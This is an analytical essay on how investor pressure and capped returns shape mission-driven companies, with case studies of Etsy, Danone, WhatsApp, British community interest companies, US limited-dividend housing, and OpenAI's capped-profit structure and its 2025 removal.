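### Etsy and Danone: small stakes in listed companies

An investor can change a company's leadership with a stake smaller than 28%. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had been a certified B Corp since 2012. The nonprofit B Lab awards this label to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The label had no legal force of its own, but to keep it, Etsy would eventually have had to become a public benefit corporation, which required shareholder approval.

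Etsy sold shares to the public in 2015 at $16 each, and two years later they traded well below that. In May 2017 black-and-white Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares, publicly attacked the company's spending and performance. On the same day Etsy reported a quarterly loss, replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its directors, Josh Silverman, and announced about 80 job cuts. Larger investors then disclosed stakes, and more cuts followed in June. In November Etsy said it would let its B Corp certification lapse rather than change its legal form to keep it.

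The hedge fund had approached the board privately in March, so its campaign may well have hastened Dickerson's departure. But the board also faced a loss and a falling share price, and could have replaced him without pressure from the fund. The fund had complained mainly about costs. The company lost its certification six months later because the new management did not think keeping it was worth a change of legal form. By the end of 2018 the share price had more than tripled, and many shareholders no doubt concluded that the old management had been the problem.

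The French food company Danone had stronger protection. In June 2020 its shareholders voted, with more than 99% of votes in favour, to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a company with social and environmental aims written into its articles. A separate committee would monitor progress, and removing the aims would require a two-thirds vote. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, had championed the change.

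Faber lost his job nine months later. Danone's shares fell by roughly a quarter in 2020, while rivals such as Nestlé did better. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, demanded new leadership. Artisan held about 3% of the shares, and Bluebell much less. On 1 March 2021 the board offered a compromise: Faber would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. The investors kept pressing, and two weeks later the board removed him from both posts.

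Investor pressure is more clearly linked to the outcome here than at Etsy, because the board first tried to keep Faber and then gave way. It is much less clear that the investors objected to the mission. Bluebell complained that Faber had struck the wrong balance between sustainability and returns, but Danone had also lagged its competitors for years, and his plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs had lost him support among employees. After he left, the company kept its legal status and its stated aims, which a 99% vote had protected, but it had lost the executive most committed to them.

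### WhatsApp: a promise with a price attached

The founders of the messaging service WhatsApp, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, said publicly that they disliked advertising. When Facebook agreed to buy the company for about $19 billion in February 2014, Koum assured users that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication".

The founders had two forms of protection. Koum joined Facebook's board, where he had one vote among several. The sale contract also contained a financial penalty, which Acton described to *Forbes* in 2018. If Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without their consent, the founders could immediately collect all the Facebook shares they would otherwise have earned over four years. The clause made breaking the promise more expensive but didn't forbid it, and the sum was small for a company of Facebook's size.

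WhatsApp began sharing some user data with Facebook in 2016, partly to improve the advertising on Facebook. Acton left in 2017 after disagreements about how WhatsApp should make money. When he tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company had only been exploring its options. He gave up shares worth about $850 million rather than fight. Koum left the following year. Facebook, by then called Meta, introduced advertisements in WhatsApp in June 2025. It put them on a separate page from conversations, so it can argue that it has kept the literal wording of Koum's promise.

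Acton was involved in the events and had a grievance, but the sequence of events supports his account. Financial need also explains much of what happened. WhatsApp had revenue of about $10 million in 2013 and lost $138 million, and in 2016 it dropped its small annual fee, so it needed another source of money. Outside shareholders probably mattered little, since the promise depended on Mark Zuckerberg, who held most of Facebook's votes and was as well protected from investors as almost any chief executive.

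### How much weight five cases can bear

The public learns about these disputes because somebody sued, resigned or wrote an angry letter. If an investor asks a company to drop a promise and accepts a refusal, the request usually goes unreported. Few outsiders would have heard of the Waterbury factory if Ben & Jerry's directors had not sued. Cases where a company gives in quietly also go unreported, but a famous brand attracts far more attention by breaking a well-known promise than by keeping it. The reported cases are therefore good evidence of how pressure works but almost useless for estimating how often it succeeds.

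These cases are also hard to separate from financial trouble. Ben & Jerry's shares had slumped before its sale, WhatsApp was losing money, and Etsy and Danone had disappointed their shareholders. The exception was craigslist, which made steady profits, didn't need eBay's money, and stayed much the same. This pattern fits the evidence from factories, where injuries rose when cash ran short. Poor results may have led to the changes by giving investors an opening to attack a promise they disliked, or by convincing the directors themselves that the company could no longer afford it. Only the Danone board visibly resisted before it gave in.

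### Votes, lawsuits, ownership and budgets

Pressure from voting rights worked fastest. At Etsy and Danone, investors with a few per cent of the shares could threaten to win over other shareholders' votes, and both chief executives were out within weeks of the public campaigns. Neither campaign needed a shareholder vote to succeed. This kind of pressure removes people more easily than it removes written commitments, although new leaders may then let the commitments lapse.

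Lawsuits were slower and their results less predictable. eBay spent years in court and never gained control of craigslist. Ben & Jerry's directors won promises of money in 2022 but could not stop the sales they objected to. Zinger's suit against Unilever went far better, because Unilever already wanted him to keep selling ice cream in Israel.

Owning the whole company gave Unilever and Facebook options that no minority shareholder has. Unilever could transfer part of the business to someone else and put the rest in a new company, whose managers then rewrote the rules for directors. It could also outlast the board, although its lawyer had said it could not. The board's independent members were gone after 25 years, and the business still exists.

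Control of budgets and management may have mattered most, though it attracted the least attention. The owner of Ben & Jerry's appointed the chief executive, judged his performance and funded the foundation. Facebook decided how WhatsApp would make money. An owner with these powers can gradually weaken a commitment through ordinary business decisions, many of which break no agreement.

Non-voting shares would have kept the hedge funds at Etsy and Danone from threatening a vote, but they would not have stopped Unilever from buying Ben & Jerry's or Facebook from buying WhatsApp, because the founders of both companies agreed to sell.

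## How does a cap on returns change what an investor wants?

The hedge funds that bought into Etsy and Danone stood to gain from every rise in the share price, so they had a reason to keep pressing the companies. A lab caps returns to weaken that incentive. The cap limits what investors can gain by using their powers but, unlike a non-voting share, leaves those powers intact.

### The payoff

Suppose an investor puts in a sum *I*, receives a share *s* of the company, and accepts a cap of *m* times the investment. If the company comes to be worth *V*, the investor receives

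min(*sV*, *mI*),

which means the smaller of the two amounts. Until the investor's share is worth *mI*, each extra dollar of company value adds *s* dollars to the payoff, exactly as it would without a cap. Beyond that point it adds nothing.

An investor who pays *I* for a share *s* of a lab, with returns capped at *m* times the investment, reaches the cap when the lab's value *V* equals *mI*/*s*. For example, someone who pays $10 million for 1% of a lab, valuing it at $1 billion, reaches a cap of 100 times (100x) when the lab is worth $100 billion. Someone who invests at a valuation of $100 billion doesn't reach a 100x cap until the lab is worth $10 trillion. Both thresholds rise if the lab sells new shares and the investor's percentage shrinks. A multiple that restrains early investors may therefore have almost no effect on later ones.

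Most investors in young companies expect to lose their money and hope for a rare, enormous success. In an invented example, each dollar invested has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning $20 and a 1% chance of returning $1,000. The expected return is 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $11.80. A 100x cap reduces the largest payout to $100 and the expected return to $2.80. The other $9 is the residual, and whoever receives it also gains an interest in growth. If a charity both receives the residual and controls the lab, its trustees have their own reason to hope for an enormous success.

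Suppose the lab considers a delay for safety testing that would cut every outcome by 10%, so that the two successes return $18 and $900. The uncapped investor's expected return falls by 10%. The investor with a 100x cap still collects $100 from the larger success and loses only on the smaller one, so their expected return falls by about 6.4%. The investor with a 15x cap loses nothing, because their expected return is $1.50 with or without the delay.

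| Cap | Expected return per dollar | After the delay | Loss | If the delay also makes success likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.80 | 10.62 | 10% | 11.68 |
| 120x | 3.00 | 2.82 | 6% | 3.10 |
| 100x | 2.80 | 2.62 | 6.4% | 2.88 |
| 18x | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 15x | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.65 |

But a lab also has to persuade people to invest. Although any cap of 18x or less makes an investor indifferent to this delay, it limits the expected return to $1.80 per dollar invested, which is little compensation for a 90% chance of losing everything. Investors who demand an expected return of $3 per dollar need a cap of 120x, and with that cap the delay still costs them 6%.

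High caps look better when testing also protects the business. In the last column of the table, the delay raises the chances of the two successes to 9.9% and 1.1%. The uncapped investor narrowly opposes the delay because it lowers the expected return from $11.80 to $11.68, while the investor with a 100x cap favours it because it raises the expected return from $2.80 to $2.88. Most of the uncapped investor's expected return comes from the size of the largest success, whereas a cap makes the likelihood of that success matter more. In this respect, a capped investor is a little like a lender, who gets the same repayment whether the borrower does well or brilliantly and mainly wants the borrower not to fail.

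This is probably the best argument for a cap as high as 100x, but it only applies to dangers that threaten the lab itself. Harm to outsiders that costs the lab nothing does not affect either investor's expected return, just as pollution cost private equity owners very little.

The example also leaves out time. A cap set as a multiple of the investment limits the total an investor can receive, however long it takes. An investor who is certain of 15 times the original stake would still rather have it in five years than in six, because the extra year cuts the annual return from about 72% to 57%. A cap can therefore remove an investor's objection to a smaller payout, but it doesn't remove the objection to a delay. The lab could raise the cap each year to compensate for waiting, but investors would then share in more of the growth.

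### Whose incentives need weakening?

The theory behind caps comes largely from attempts to explain why non-profit businesses exist. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann defined a non-profit as an organisation that may make profits but may not distribute them to the people who control it. He argued in 1980 that this ban reassures customers who cannot judge what they are buying. Parents who pay a nursery in advance, for example, may worry that it will hire cheaper and less competent staff. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Hansmann's explanation was the standard one for five decades.

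Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a simple model. An entrepreneur collects the price first and then chooses the quality *q*, which costs *c*(*q*) to provide and which no court can verify. Skimping saves money. It also has a cost that isn't financial, *b* for each unit of quality withheld, which may be a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The owner of a for-profit company raises quality until the cost of one more unit equals *b*:

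*c*′(*q*) = *b*.

The head of a non-profit cannot take the savings home. He can spend them only on perquisites such as better offices and longer holidays, and each dollar spent this way is worth only *d* to him, where *d* is less than 1. He therefore raises quality until

*c*′(*q*) = *b*/*d*.

If a dollar of perquisites is worth 50 cents to someone running a nonprofit, he will keep improving quality until the last unit of it costs twice the most a for-profit owner would pay.

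Safety testing resembles quality in this model, since customers can rarely check how much a lab has done. Weaker profit incentives give more weight to an entrepreneur's existing concern for quality, but they do not create that concern. If *b* were zero, because the entrepreneur had no conscience and no reputation to lose, both kinds of company would provide the bare minimum.

Like the coal mine model, this one is about the person who makes the decisions. A cap on outside investors doesn't bind founders or staff unless the lab caps their equity too, and a founder has much more say than an investor over when to release an AI model. Capping everyone's equity would fix this, but the lab would then have to compete for staff with rivals that offer unlimited gains. Glaeser and Shleifer describe a partial alternative that many non-profits use, appointing board members who have little use for perks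 or who are donors themselves.

Money from sympathetic investors is no substitute for weaker profit incentives. In the model, a donation to a non-profit raises quality because the more perquisites its head already has, the less he wants another dollar's worth. A donation to a for-profit company does not, because the owner can keep the money and has as much reason to skimp as before. An investor who accepts a low return to help an uncapped lab may therefore make it richer without making it more careful.

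Two further results are a problem for AI labs. First, the commitment has value only if the entrepreneur cannot later convert the company and take the profits. Second, a very profitable company is unlikely to be a non-profit, because a person can enjoy only so many perquisites. Founders who expect their lab to make more money give up more by renouncing it, and would gain more by changing their minds.

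The evidence that non-profits behave better is mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research finding that for-profit nursing homes gave residents more sedatives, a cheap way to keep them calm. They also acknowledge that some researchers comparing hospitals had trouble finding any difference in observable quality. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what non-profit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. This criticism should be taken seriously, because a manager who has little to gain from cutting corners may also have little to lose.

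### Does a cap attract better investors?

Even if a cap changed nobody's incentives, it might help by putting off investors who care only about money. The legal scholars Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean develop a version of this idea in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Creative Financing for Social Enterprise*. They compare a company with a social purpose to a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, and neither will wait for the stag without trusting the other to wait too. Founders fear that investors will sell out the mission, and investors who accept less money for its sake fear the same of founders.

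Brakman Reiser and Dean propose FLY Paper (short for "flexible low-yield"), a long-term bond that pays less than the market rate and carries no vote. An investor who wanted only money would buy an ordinary bond, so buying FLY Paper is a sign of commitment. The bond also restrains the founders, because if they agree to sell their shares, the bondholders can convert their bonds into shares on favourable terms and take much of the gain.

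A return cap resembles FLY Paper's low yield but comes with no equivalent of its conversion right, so it does nothing to reassure investors about the founders. Brakman Reiser and Dean admit that even the conversion right deters only an outright sale. Managers can still drift from the mission through a series of small decisions. Companies have also shown little interest in FLY Paper, and Impact Entrepreneur treats it as an example of the gap between financial design and what the market adopts.

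A high cap may not screen out anyone. In the worked example, a 100x cap, the level OpenAI set for its first investors, leaves an expected return of $2.80. An investor who would settle for $2.50 from a venture this risky will accept that cap even if they don't care about safety. One who demands $3 will refuse it but accept a 120x cap. A cap deters purely financial investors only if it pushes the expected return below what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk, and nobody knows the true odds when the lab sets the cap.

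A low cap is a better filter, but it can still admit the wrong investors. An investor who believes the chance of the $20 outcome is 30%, not 9%, expects $4.65 for each dollar even with a 15x cap, and may invest out of optimism alone. A chip supplier might accept a poor return on its shares because it expects to make its money selling chips to the lab. The lab has to rule out these motives before it treats acceptance of a cap as a sign of commitment. It also has to find enough committed investors, and studies of impact investing have tried to measure how much return such people will actually give up.

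### Community interest companies

Since 2005, Britain has had a type of company with capped returns, the community interest company (CIC), for businesses with a social purpose. An "asset lock" forbids a CIC to transfer assets for less than their market value, and if the company closes, its remaining assets go to another body with a similar lock. The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) describes two caps on dividends that worked alongside the lock. A company could distribute no more than 35% of its available profits, and each share could pay no more than the Bank of England's base rate plus 5%, calculated on the sum originally paid for it.

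Few investors bought shares in community interest companies (CICs), and take-up didn't improve after the regulator raised the dividend limit per share to 20% in 2010. By November 2013, only 1,107 of the 8,666 CICs had shares that could pay capped dividends to private investors. Very few had ever declared a dividend, and almost all of those had calculated it wrongly.

The regulator gave an example of how badly the two caps fitted together. Four founders each own a single £1 share, and their company makes £2,858 in distributable profit. The 35% cap allows £1,000 in total dividends. But even if the per-share cap were 40% of the share's original price, twice the real limit, each founder would receive only 40p. A cap based on money invested gives very little to people who mostly contributed work. An AI lab that wanted to cap returns to its founders and staff would have the same problem and would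 need to base the cap on something else.

When the regulator consulted on the caps in 2013, 22 of the 38 respondents who addressed them said the double cap was too cumbersome and a barrier to investment. One fund manager said its funds had never invested in a CIC and were very unlikely to do so under the existing rules. Nine respondents disagreed, and several worried about making CICs more like ordinary commercial companies. The caps probably did keep out profit-seekers, along with most other investors. But investors also had other reasons to hesitate, including CICs' lack of the tax advantages that charities have.

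In October 2014 the regulator abolished the limit per share and kept the 35% cap (CIC Regulator, *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place*, 2014). She had concluded that the asset lock, annual public reports and light regulation were mainly what kept CICs to their purpose, and that the double cap played no significant part.

CICs have since multiplied. The CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) counted 37,081 in March 2025, after a record 8,376 new registrations in a year. That total includes companies that cannot pay dividends at all, so it is not evidence that capped shares became popular. The CICs it profiles include a repair workshop in Market Harborough and a network of outdoor swimming groups, and several of them rely on grants. A legal lock on profits can last for decades in organisations like these, but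 they have never had to raise billions of dollars from investors who could invest elsewhere.

### Limited-dividend housing

American housing is a harder test, because the capped owners' property became very valuable. In the 1960s the federal government offered developers cheap, insured mortgages to build rental homes for low- and moderate-income families. "Limited-dividend" owners could earn no more than 6% a year on their original investment. Any surplus went into a restricted account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preservation of HUD-Assisted Housing*.

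The mortgages ran for 40 years, but to attract developers, officials put clauses in many contracts that let owners end the restrictions by repaying after 20. In most cases, owners could then also keep whatever was left in the restricted account. As the National Housing Law Project points out, only profit-seeking owners had this right, so non-profit owners had to stay for the full term.

By the 1980s some owners had a very strong incentive to leave the programme. *Rental Housing* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described a Boston project whose owners had invested $396,000. The 6% cap limited them to about $24,000 a year while they stayed in the programme, but the property's value had risen from $10.6 million to more than $61 million over 20 years.

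GAO auditors asked owners in four cities about their plans. Owners in Boston and Los Angeles wanted to leave the program because their buildings had become very valuable, they could earn far more than 6% elsewhere, and they feared that Congress would change the rules. Owners in Denver and Houston, where property values had stagnated or fallen, planned to stay and collect their subsidies. The cap was much the same in all four cities, but it bothered owners only where the market offered much more than the cap allowed.

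Congress did change the rules in 1987, when it passed a temporary law that blocked most early repayments. In 1990 it replaced this with a programme that limited departures and paid owners to stay, in some cases by letting them earn higher returns. Both laws faced legal challenges and are no longer in force. About 1,409 owners repaid early between 1998 and 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Nearly 46,000 Units of Project-Based Section 8 Housing Lost Since 2005* reports that early repayments affected 13,156 homes between 2005 and 2014.

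Tenants often faced higher rents after owners left. In a similar rural programme, the GAO's *Rural Rental Housing* (1988) found that rents rose by 91% in California, 64% in Minnesota and 14% in South Carolina after owners repaid their loans. *Multifamily Properties*, a study by the federal housing department (HUD), found that owners were more likely to leave if their rents were below market level, but that some of the homes they took out of the programmes remained affordable.

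The need for capital can shorten a commitment before anyone signs it, as happened in New York. The state's Mitchell-Lama housing programme, which also limited owners' profits, at first required owners to stay for 35 years. In 1959 the state cut this to 15 years to encourage building (Scofield, Combs and Barr, 2022), and owners can now leave after 20. According to CityRealty's summary of an official report, owners in New York City had withdrawn more than 24,000 homes from this and a related programme before 2004, and had since withdrawn, or given notice to withdraw, over 25,000 more.

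The housing caps gave hundreds of thousands of families affordable homes for at least 20 years, the period many of the contracts promised. Their weakness was the exit clauses, which officials added because they needed private developers. A lab that needs investors may be tempted to add a similar exit, either by writing an expiry date into the cap or by keeping the power to change it.

Even a small chance that the cap will disappear changes what an investor wants. The investor with the 15x cap had no objection to the lab's delay. If that investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab will scrap the cap, the expected return per dollar invested rises from $1.50 to $2.53, and the delay now reduces it by about 4.7%. Scrapping the cap for certain would be worth another $10.30 per dollar invested. That investor therefore has little reason to argue over a release date but a very strong reason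 to press for the cap's removal.

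## Why did OpenAI's cap on returns not last?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. The founding donors pledged $1 billion, but Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from tax records that the lab received only a fraction of it. Computing soon cost more than donations could cover. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could sell stakes to investors and capped what they could earn. The cap lasted until October 2025.

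### The 2019 design

OpenAI (2019) described the new company, OpenAI LP, as "capped-profit". It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits. The non-profit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners, each with a cap on returns negotiated in advance. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit.

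OpenAI predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. It capped employees' returns too. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI's paperwork for investors opened with an unusually blunt warning in a purple box. Investors had to agree that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company also told them that it might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research. A later version of the warning advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

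OpenAI also left itself free to change the structure. It hoped the structure would last until its mission was complete, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

Some observers thought a 100x cap was too high to matter. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would not reach it until the investment had returned $1 billion. The economist Luigi Zingales called the cap "almost infinite return" in Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?*. These critics were largely right about the first round, but later investors had lower caps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then, according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

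### Microsoft's share

Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, putting in $13 billion through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Fortune (2019) reported that it was not part of the round with the 100x cap.

Kahn described the 2023 deal's order of payments, which financiers call a waterfall, from documents he had seen. OpenAI's first investors would get their original money back before anyone else. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and 49% after that until it had made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees would also receive 49%, until they had earned about $150 billion. Once both groups had reached their limits, their shares of the profits would pass to the non-profit.

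These limits were a long way off. OpenAI would have needed about $17 billion of profit for Microsoft to recover its money and another $188 billion for Microsoft to reach its cap. In 2022 OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of $544.5 million.

The $92 billion figure came up again in May 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A lawyer showed him a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president to its board. GeekWire reported that a footnote described a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. If the increase applied to the whole $92 billion, Microsoft's limit would have reached $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten.

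A rising cap gives an investor less reason to hurry, so this clause may have made Microsoft a little more tolerant of delay. But each increase reduced the residual left for the non-profit.

The cap also did not cover all of Microsoft's income from OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft earned money from OpenAI through payments for cloud computing, a share of profits, and a return on its equity investment (reported by Piedmont Exedra). A strategic investor that sells computing to the lab can still want it to train larger models and serve more customers after reaching the cap, because both require more computing.

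### Money with conditions attached

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Shortly before the deal closed, BTW Media reported that the money would come as convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares, and that the valuation depended on ending both the non-profit's control and the caps on returns. Engadget's *OpenAI rakes in over $6 billion in new funding*, citing Axios, reported that investors could take their money back if OpenAI failed to convert into an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI had two years to convert, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*.

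These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but OpenAI later confirmed the main point in its letter to the attorney general. It wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that the money it did secure depended on "near-term structure changes".

On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, and it published the next condition in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The first instalment, $10 billion, was due in April. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, and $10 billion if it did not. SoftBank planned to pass some of the investment on to others, so missing the deadline would have cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion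 and the whole round from $40 billion to $30 billion, as NBC Philadelphia reported.

News reports generally described this as a demand that OpenAI become a for-profit company. SoftBank's own wording was narrower, requiring OpenAI to change who got paid and how much without mentioning the non-profit's control. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. OpenAI went ahead with the new payment terms in October, and SoftBank paid its final $22.5 billion on 26 December (TechInformed).

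Staged financing gave SoftBank effective leverage over OpenAI, so it did not need a vote or a seat on the board. It promised more money than OpenAI could easily get elsewhere and made about a quarter of the round depend on removing the cap.

### The argument over removing it

OpenAI explained its plan in a December 2024 blog post, saying that it needed "more capital than we imagined" and that investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

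OpenAI made the case in more detail in its letter to the attorney general. GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing to develop as the first GPT model had two years earlier. Competitors without a charitable mission were spending heavily. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. These companies could also offer researchers shares that were easy to understand. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no duty to the public would build AGI instead.

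OpenAI was trying to persuade a regulator, so it had a strong incentive to stress the danger of keeping its existing structure. But SoftBank's terms support its claim that investors cared about the structure. The argument is weaker as a defence of the particular deal OpenAI made. It explains why OpenAI needed a great deal of money, but OpenAI might have offered new investors higher caps, or uncapped shares alongside older capped ones.

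Opponents had already written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), came from legal and AI experts, non-profit organisations and former OpenAI employees, and quoted Altman's defence of the cap. In 2020 he had said that a successful AGI project might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that. In May 2023 he had told Congress that binding profit caps were among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked why OpenAI now treated these safeguards as obstacles. They warned that paying above-cap profits to shareholders could be "a massive reallocation of wealth" away from the public.

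But the critics were mainly concerned about control. Under the December plan, a public benefit corporation would have run the business while the non-profit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. In May 2025, OpenAI largely accepted their argument about control but not their argument about the cap.

Musk's lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI was free to make these changes. Musk, who had co-founded the lab and given it an estimated $38 million to $44 million, argued that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. But he was poorly placed to defend the cap. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified that Musk had insisted on control and most of the economic interest when the founders discussed for-profit structures in 2017. Asked whether a capped-profit company would have honoured the original agreement, Musk said, "It depends on how high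 the cap is," and added that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point" (Fortune (2026)).

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

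### What the non-profit gave up

The recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Everyone with a financial interest now held ordinary stock with no cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26%, worth about $130 billion, while current and former employees and other investors held 47%. Microsoft received roughly 27%, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion.

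Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, had promised that the non-profit would receive "full value" for its existing stake (Fortune (2024)). Whether it did depends on how much the residual was worth, which depends on how successful OpenAI will be.

Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of *V* to all its owners, and that the capped owners can claim *C* of it. The old residual is worth *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *C*. The new stake is worth 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

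*V* = *C*/0.74.

*C* is roughly $255 billion on Kahn's figures, the sum of Microsoft's $13 billion investment, its $92 billion profit and the other owners' $150 billion. The residual is therefore worth more than the fixed stake once total payouts pass about $345 billion. If all the caps had risen by 20% a year for ten years, *C* would be about $1,580 billion and the break-even point about $2,130 billion.

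| Total paid out ($ billion) | Residual under the 2023 caps | Residual after ten yearly increases | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 500 | 245 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 995 | 0 | 325 |
| 5,000 | 4,745 | 3,421 | 1,300 |

The example leaves out investors who joined after 2023, new shares that shrink the Foundation's percentage, and the smaller capped stake that the non-profit held alongside the residual. Even so, it shows that the non-profit gains from the trade if OpenAI is a moderate success, or if it takes so long to pay out that the rising caps use up the residual, but loses if OpenAI is the enormous success that its founders were planning for.

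We can't tell which is more likely from the $500 billion valuation at the time, because a safe business and a gamble can have the same valuation. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing, so the expected total is $500 billion. On average, the residual would then be worth about $475 billion under the 2023 caps, or $342 billion after ten increases, and the 26% stake would be worth $130 billion.

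OpenAI's best answer is that keeping the caps would have made the large success less likely, because OpenAI could not have raised the money. That is reasonable, but the effect would have to be very large. In this example, the non-profit does better with the fixed stake only if keeping the 2023 caps would have cut the chance of the large success from 10% to below about 2.7%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The warrant would give the Foundation back some of the gains if OpenAI became enormously successful. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant", so outsiders can't tell how much of the Foundation's lost residual it would replace.

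Taylor presented the new arrangement as an advantage, saying that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth (Fortune (2025)). The old residual gave the non-profit an even larger interest in growth, though critics of the change might see a conflict of interest in the new stake. In the gamble above, a safety delay that lowered the total payout by 10% would reduce the non-profit's expected payout by $50 billion under the 2023 caps and cost the capped investors nothing. With ordinary shares, the Foundation would lose $13 billion and everyone else would lose $37 billion.

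The cap had therefore moved the financial cost of caution onto a charity, most of whose directors could not personally keep any of the money. Removing the cap moved most of that cost back to investors and employees, who can. This matters more for safety decisions than whether the Foundation got a fair price.

Microsoft did well from the exchange. Under the 2023 terms it could have received at most $105 billion, including its original investment, before any yearly increases. Its new stake was worth more than that on paper the day Microsoft received it. In return, Microsoft gave up its large share of OpenAI's early profits, which would have started at 75%. The restructuring also gave Microsoft rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, which the original agreements had excluded. Nadella agreed in court that Microsoft now held more of the company than the non-profit did, and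 said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk.

A new cap has replaced the old one in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The Information reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would stop at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. This limits what one business partner can collect and leaves more for all the shareholders.

### Raising money without a cap

OpenAI has raised far more money since it removed the cap. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest a further $30 billion, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13% (SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)).

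By the autumn, however, ordinary shares no longer brought in all the money OpenAI wanted. It had first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relayed reports that it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the target to about $20 billion after AI stocks fell. Investment still involved conditions and side deals after the cap was gone. The largest backers were likely to be investors from the United Arab Emirates, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity there.

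OpenAI's plan to list its shares in 2027 has already reversed the argument about its structure. In July 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic groups, asked the US securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks to investors, as the coalition explained in Fortune (2026). It argued, among other things, that many buyers would be surprised by the non-profit's role. The listing will bring in shareholders who never saw the warning in the purple box on OpenAI's early investor paperwork.

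### Why it failed

The cap never limited a payout, because OpenAI had no profits to distribute. In 2024 it expected revenue of about $3.7 billion and losses of up to $5 billion.

On paper, some investors were much closer to their limits. The venture capital firm Thrive first invested in 2022, when OpenAI was worth $29 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter*). An investor who entered at that price with a cap of nine times would have reached it at a valuation of $261 billion, if new shares had not diluted the stake. SoftBank's 2025 deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. Thrive's own cap may have been different, but anyone on similar terms would have gained little from OpenAI's further growth. By August 2026 Thrive was selling part of its holding, and a buyer would have paid much less for shares that were about to stop gaining value.

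New investors had a different problem. The price they were paying made sense only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, and a low cap would have taken away much of their gain if it did. They could also buy shares in competitors that had no cap. They were in much the same position as the Boston landlords who wanted to escape their 6% limit. The most likely explanation for the cap's failure is that it would eventually have limited investors' returns, while rivals offered shares without a cap.

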